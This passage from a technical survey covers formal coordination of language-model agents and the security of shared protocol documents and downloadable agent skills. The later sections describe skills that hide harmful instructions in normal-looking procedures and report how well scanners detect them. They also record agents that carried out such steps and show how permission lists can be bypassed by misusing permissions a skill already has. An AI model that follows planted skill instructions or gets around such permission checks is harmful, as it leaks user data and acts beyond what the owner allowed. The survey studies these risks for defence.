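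The procedure also doesn't check that the protocol suits the task. The language model translates the description, and TLC checks only the translation, so a protocol in which the editor publishes the paper without waiting for the reviewer could pass all four of TLC's tests. Translation is generally a weak point. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which at most 34.2% of language models' translations of planning problems into a formal language had the right meaning.

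### Deadlock-free by construction

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a method that avoids the cycle of checking and repair. A developer writes one global protocol in a language based on message sequence charts, which resemble Agent UML diagrams. A program called ZipperGen then derives a local program for each agent, a step called projection. The local programs derived from any well-typed global protocol cannot deadlock.

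The first example has four participants. A planner makes a plan and decides whether it needs a review. If it does, a human reviewer criticises the plan and sends the comments to an orchestrator. In either case, an executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the orchestrator, which writes a summary.

Simply cutting this protocol into four parts doesn't work. The executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan, and the orchestrator then has a result but cannot tell whether to expect comments as well. In the section on received nets, the assistant had a similar problem with choices that belong to its partner. Bollig and colleagues solve it by giving every choice and every loop an owner. The owner decides and sends its decision to everyone else who takes part in any of the branches. The projection gives these local programs:

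| Participant | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make the plan. Decide whether it needs a review and tell the reviewer and the orchestrator. If so, send the plan to the reviewer, and otherwise record that there was no review. Send the plan to the executor. |
| Reviewer | Receive the decision. If there is a review, receive the plan, review it and send the comments to the orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the orchestrator. |
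| Orchestrator | Receive the decision. If there is a review, receive the comments. Receive the result and write the summary. |

The executor gets no message about the decision because it does the same thing in both cases. The orchestrator now reads the comments before the result even if the result arrives first.

Bollig and colleagues prove that every partial run of the projected programs can continue to a complete one, in which every message sent is received. This is close to the "can always finish" and "finishes cleanly" parts of soundness. They have checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result applies to every protocol in the language, so nobody has to list the reachable states of each one. The total size of the local programs grows at most in proportion to the length of the protocol times the number of agents.

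The proof assumes that every model call, tool call and human action eventually returns something, that loops end, and that channels deliver messages in order. If a model never answers, or a person ignores a request, the agents that depend on the answer wait forever. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. Adding them would raise the same problem as late bids in the contract net.

A deadlock-free protocol can still be unsafe. In the example, the planner sends the plan to the executor without waiting for the review, so the executor may carry out a harmful plan before the reviewer has read it. Bollig and colleagues designed the example this way so that the review affects the summary without delaying the work. A developer who wants the review to come first has to write a protocol in which the executor waits for the reviewer's approval, and projection preserves that order.

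Since projection works for any well-typed protocol, a language model can write one while the system is running. In a small test, six models had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculators:

(2 − 4) · (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x)

The prompt required the whole result to be 0 if the last division was by zero. Each model had ten runs of up to eight attempts. ZipperGen accepted GPT-4.1's first protocol in every run, but only six of the ten protocols gave the right answer. The other four replaced only the impossible division with 0 and returned −10. Three smaller models never produced a protocol that ZipperGen accepted. The four wrong protocols were also free of deadlock, because the proof covers how the agents coordinate, not what they compute.

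### Frameworks that run Petri nets

HASH's *Petri Net-Powered Agents* says that the company coordinates agents with Petri nets and can guarantee, for example, that a person approves a deployment before it happens. Suppose a deployment starts with a token in the place "waiting". The transition "Approve" moves the token to "approved", and "Deploy" moves it from there to "deployed". If no other transition adds a token to "approved" or "deployed", nothing can be deployed without "Approve" firing first, whatever the rest of the net does. A program can confirm this by reading the net's arrows. The guarantee also depends on the software letting only a person fire "Approve", which the net does not show.

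In Agentic-Nets, an agent's role is a net. The project's example, a developer called Devon, consists of an inbox place, a transition that plans the work, a transition that runs a coding agent, a router for the results, and a path that returns errors to a product manager. If Devon fails, a person can see which transition failed and with which token. Most frameworks define a role only through a prompt, which provides no such record.

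The framework also sorts transitions by operation into six types, PASS, MAP, HTTP, LLM, AGENT and COMMAND, so the net distinguishes a call to a language model from a web request or a command on a computer. The types resemble the four labels of de Silva's nets but carry less detail. A checker could mark every COMMAND as sensitive and test whether the net can reach one without an approval, rather than guessing from names as Agentproof does. The types do not limit what a model writes into a token, so a harmless-looking path can still carry a harmful command.

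TB-CSPN uses coloured Petri nets and separates understanding text from coordinating agents. A language model reads a document once and attaches weighted topics to a token. For a news item about a new chip, the token might carry the topic "AI sector" with a weight of 0.9. Transitions fire when a weight passes a threshold, and fixed rules or a human supervisor determine what happens next. The language model does not direct the other agents, but the topic weights it assigns determine which transitions can fire. These weights are unknown before the run, so a check made then would have to treat whether each threshold is passed as a free choice, as safety propagation treats Pred labels.

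The TB-CSPN paper claims that its net provides formal guarantees such as freedom from deadlock, but the evidence it offers is measurements. On 30 news items, TB-CSPN took 62.5% less time per item than a comparable LangGraph workflow. It also made 66.7% fewer model calls, because it is designed to use one call per item where the LangGraph version uses three. In another test with up to 100 agents, total memory use stayed almost constant, and the paper concludes that TB-CSPN avoids the explosion in the number of states that Petri nets are known for. But that explosion is a problem for checking a net rather than running one, and the test did not measure the number of reachable markings.

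## Protocols and skills that language-model agents receive from others

Developers usually write the workflows that tools such as APSIS check, and can repair them if the check fails. De Silva's travel assistant, however, had to judge a protocol from an auctioneer it had never dealt with. Many language-model agents are now in that position. Some receive protocol documents from other agents, and many more follow "skills" that their users download from public marketplaces. Both are mostly ordinary text, so the agents don't need to share a special notation, but the receiver has no Petri net to check.

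### How two agents adopt a protocol document

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora, a system meant to make conversations between language-model agents cheaper. Agents can discuss almost anything in ordinary language, but a language model has to process every message. A fixed message format costs far less to run, but a programmer normally has to implement it for each agent. Agora's agents use ordinary language for rare exchanges and agree on a format for frequent ones. They record the format in a plain-text protocol document that contains everything an agent needs to take part. An agent's language model can then write a routine, a short program that handles these messages without further calls to the model.

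Agents refer to a document by its hash, a short string that a program computes from the text and that changes if the text does. When an agent called Alice contacts an agent called Bob, the exchange goes as follows:

1. Alice sends the hash of a protocol document, a list of addresses where Bob can download the document, and a request in the format that the document prescribes.
2. Bob looks up the hash. If Bob already has a routine for this protocol, the routine answers the request.
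3. If Bob does not have the document, it downloads a copy, checks that the hash matches, and stores the text for later use.
4. If Bob cannot use the protocol, it replies "rejected". Otherwise its language model works out the answer.
5. If many requests of this kind arrive, Bob has its model write a routine for them.

In one demonstration, an agent called Alice handled bookings for guided tours of London and another called Bob supplied weather forecasts. They agreed that Alice would send a place and a date, and that Bob would return the temperature, the rainfall and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating this protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043, compared with $0.020 for an average exchange in ordinary language, so the protocol saved money by the third use. In a larger demonstration, 100 agents handled 1,000 requests for $7.67, compared with $36.23 using only ordinary language.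 The agents shared documents through three databases, so one agent could adopt a protocol that two others had negotiated.

This is close to what de Silva proposed, except that ordinary language replaces the generic request-reply protocol that every agent had to know beforehand, and the models' general knowledge replaces much of the shared vocabulary. The Petri net for the weather protocol is the request-reply net, with the same five markings. But a protocol document describes messages and leaves the internal steps to each agent, whereas de Silva's nets include these steps so that the receiver can examine them.

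### What a matching hash proves

An agent that receives a protocol document checks whether the hash matches and whether it can use the protocol. In the larger demonstration, agents also had their models look for existing documents that suited the task, which took up 22% of the total cost. Marro and colleagues describe no step in which an agent checks whether a protocol is safe to adopt. For example, a document for booking tours could require the customer's card number with every enquiry. The agent would adopt the protocol because the hash matches, the agent knows the number, and the protocol suits the task. A routine would then send the number each time without a model reading the messages, so the agent's best chance to object is before it adopts the protocol.

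A matching hash shows that Bob has the text Alice referred to. It doesn't show who wrote the text or whether following it is wise, since anyone can compute the hash of a harmful document. It also doesn't link a new version to an old one, because any change produces a new hash. Agora uses an old hash function, SHA1. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same SHA1 hash, so an author who prepares two texts in advance might be able to swap one for the other.

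Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compared Agora with three other designs: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). They rated the likelihood and impact of twelve weaknesses from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings, counting 6 or 9 as high risk. Agora's overall risk was high both when agents exchange messages and when protocols change. Agents can state their identities without proving them, and nobody has to sign a document, so outdated or fake documents can spread through the network. Anbiaee and colleagues also point out that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and has no model of an attacker.

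These ratings are judgements about the designs, since there were few public deployments. The criticism that Agora does not enforce document integrity seems too strong for a single download, because an altered copy would fail the hash check. The criticism does hold for where documents come from, since anyone can circulate a new one.

Other protocols have similar gaps. *AgentRFC* (2026) reports that none of the agent protocols it examines cryptographically binds an agent to the capabilities it advertises. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 protocols and finds good support for delivering and formatting messages but little for clarifying or verifying what they mean. If one agent asks another to book a flight to Springfield, these protocols deliver the request but have no built-in step for asking which Springfield. FIPA's broker detected the same kind of ambiguity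 with Frankfurt.

### Agent skills

A skill is a folder that contains a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and often scripts and reference material. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products now support it. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of available skills at more than 1.4 million.

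*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses skills. At the start of a session, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, it reads that skill's full instructions and may then run its scripts. The agent usually sees a script's output but not its code, so the agent cannot notice what else the script does.

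According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), installing a skill just means copying its folder, and the skill can then use whatever files, network access and credentials the agent already has. Most of this authority is not recorded anywhere the user could inspect beforehand. An author may list the tools a skill needs, but the standard does not require the agent's software to enforce the list. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code uses the list when deciding which tool calls to permit, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

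Researchers found that a user's approval applies to a skill's name, not to a particular version, so an author can change the instructions later without asking again. Agora's hashes would solve this, since a changed skill would have a new hash and need a new approval. Neither system both fixes the version and checks what that version does.

### How well scanners find harmful skills

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them with a scanner that combines fixed rules and language-model classifiers. The scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the analysed skills. The most common kinds could let data leak out (13.3%) or let a skill gain more access than its purpose requires (11.8%).

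"Vulnerability" here includes carelessness, such as not specifying the exact version of a software package that the skill relies on. Only 5.2% of the skills had a pattern serious enough to suggest malice. On hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the scanner's warnings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If these rates hold for the whole collection, the false warnings and the missed skills nearly cancel out, and about 27% of the skills are vulnerable. The count excludes skills that had already disappeared from the marketplaces, which may have been worse than average.

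A scanner that does well on ordinary skills may do much worse on skills with harm hidden in a normal-looking procedure. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. Ten of the malicious tasks use real skills from a marketplace, and the other 81 use popular harmless skills that the researchers altered.

| Scanner | Malicious tasks flagged (of 91) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 50) |
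|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, fixed rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, fixed rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own language-model judge | 80 | 2 |

SkillScan, the strongest outside scanner, had a detection rate of 82.5% on the test set built by its developers, Liu and colleagues, but only 55% on these tasks. AgentTrap's judge did much better, but one team wrote its instructions and built most of the tasks, so it would probably find fewer harmful skills on other tasks.

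The software that runs the agent also affects whether an attack succeeds, and a scanner that examines only the skill cannot predict this effect. Zhuang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, on the malicious tasks. With a minimal set of tools, the harmful step succeeded in 17 tasks and the agent blocked or refused 30. Inside Claude Code, it succeeded in 33 and the agent blocked 56. The agent blocked more attacks in Claude Code, but it also followed the skills far enough to encounter more of them.

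### Checking what a skill is allowed to do

Scanners mostly check whether a skill is malicious, whereas the travel assistant's access lists specified which actions the owner permits. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) report 705 skills on the registry ClawHub that tell the agent to download a program and run it in one step, although every scanner and the registry's own judge had rated them clean. Many organisations forbid this whoever the publisher is, so a skill rated clean can still break the owner's rules. The number overstates how common the practice is, since 506 of the skills come from a single publisher. Taneja and Weber also have a commercial interest in the distinction, because their company develops a tool that checks each command before an agent runs it.

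Other researchers test whether a skill can reach resources beyond those it declares. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents SkillFortify, which runs this test and gives each skill that passes a certificate that a program can check. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains how such a test can be reliable without running the scripts. The analyser replaces each value with a summary, such as a pattern that covers all possible file names, and computes every effect the script could have. If it cannot summarise some code, it assumes that the code could do anything. A script passes only if it declares all its possible effects, so the method can raise false alarms but should not miss an undeclared effect. The method covers the scripts and the language model's tool calls, but not the rest of the model's behaviour.

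A declaration is weaker protection than an access list because the skill's author writes the declaration. A hostile author can declare every permission the skill needs to do harm and still pass the test, so the owner has to decide whether the declared permissions are acceptable.

SkillGuard, a system by Pan and colleagues, enforces declarations while the agent works by blocking any tool call that a list of permissions does not cover. They tested it on 50 skills with three agents, adding harmful instructions that were either stated openly or worded to blend in with the rest of the skill.

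| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction carried out, obvious wording | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| Harmful instruction carried out, blended wording | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Legitimate task completed, blended wording | 87.1% | 80.6% |

The researchers wrote the permission lists themselves, based on the harmless original skills, so the test covers tampering with a good skill but not skills whose author was hostile from the start. The test also approved every request for a declared permission, which made it stricter in that respect than real use, where a user might refuse some.

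The attacks that got through either misused permissions the skill already had or did harm through content. A skill for sending email needs permission to send email, and the permission list cannot show whether the user wanted a particular message. In attacks through content, a skill for editing documents could, for example, change the meaning of a text using only its normal permission to write files.

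### If a skill came with a net

None of these studies uses Petri nets, so the comparison below is an inference from the earlier examples. It starts with a sample skill from Liu and colleagues that reviews code by reading the source files, running a script called analyze.py on each, and writing a report. The net below adds an option, invented here, to send the report to an outside service. The places k0 to k3 are stages, and k3 is the final one.

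| Transition | Label | Takes a token from | Adds a token to |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Action[V1, execute, read-files, project] | k0 | k1 |
| v2 | Action[V2, execute, analyze.py, results-of(V1)] | k1 | k2 |
| v3 | Action[V3, write, report, results-of(V2)] | k2 | k3 |
| v4 | Send[agent, inform, service, results-of(V2)] | k2 | k3 |

Access lists and safety propagation would work on this net without change. If the owner forbids sending reports outside the company, the agent marks v4 unsafe. A token in k2 can still leave through v3, so the agent accepts the skill and saves the report locally.

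The script is a black box in this net, like the function Makechoice() in the travel assistant's net. An analysis of the script's possible effects would supply the missing information. If the analysis shows that analyze.py may contact an outside server, the agent also marks v2 unsafe. Since v2 is the only way out of k1, the mark spreads back through k1 and v1 to k0, and the agent rejects the skill.

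A net could also stop some of the misuse that SkillGuard misses, because a permission list doesn't limit the order or number of actions. For example, the owner could add a place to an email skill's net with one token for each message the user has asked for, and make every Send transition take a token from it. The skill could then send no more messages than the user requested. The owner can do this to a stranger's net without trusting its author, since an extra input place can prevent firings but never make new ones possible. The owner should then check again that the conversation can finish. Harmful content would still get through, since even a coloured token would carry the text without showing whether it is harmful.

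Information flow is harder to check. The test for causal places needs an added place for each stored variable, and a language model's context, the text available to it, acts as one large variable that almost every step reads and writes. Once the agent has read a private file, any later message could depend on it, so the test would flag every later Send. These alarms would have some basis, but they would be too frequent to act on. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) deals with skills that are harmless alone but insecure together. In a net, this could happen if one skill reads private data into the context and another sends messages from it. Checking each skill's net separately would miss the problem.

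Soundness matters more for protocol documents than for skills, because most skills direct a single agent, which has no partner to wait for. A protocol document with fixed message formats and two roles, like the one for weather forecasts, is easy to draw as a Petri net, and a program could test whether the conversation always finishes.

### Text without fixed steps

Someone would first have to write the net for a skill, and much of a skill's text does not describe steps. *Skill Coverage* (2026) uses a language model to extract rules from skills, which people then check and correct. One rule for drawing files requires the agent to list the layers before it extracts any shapes, which translates directly into a place between two transitions. Another forbids imposing a standard format on a spreadsheet that has its own conventions. A Pred label could contain that condition, but no simple program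 could decide whether it is true. The paper does not treat skills as complete formal specifications, and a net that included only rules of the first kind would omit some of the skill's instructions.

A hostile author could also supply a harmless net with harmful instructions. The agent would approve the net and then follow the instructions. Checking that the two match requires understanding the text, which again means relying on scanners that make errors.

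Even a net that accurately represents a skill describes only what the agent is supposed to do. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent may follow a skill's guidance, follow part of it, reinterpret it or go beyond it. Taneja and Weber tested one agent with 39 real skills in an isolated environment and compared its commands with the skills' documentation. Of the 144 commands it ran, only two appeared word for word in the documentation, and 50 (34.7%) had a kind of effect not found in any of the skill's code examples. None of these effects was more severe than those in the documentation, but the test did not include deliberately deceptive skills.

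De Silva's assistant could not depart from its net in this way. Software around a language model could also enforce a net by tracking the marking and refusing any tool call that does not match an enabled transition. The results of the check would then apply to the agent's actions, whatever instructions the text contained. The labels would have to name kinds of effect, since exact commands would almost never match. Even so, software enforcing a net built only from the skills' code examples would have refused about a third of the commands in Taneja and Weber's test. The mediator in the TraceFix experiments had a similar drawback.
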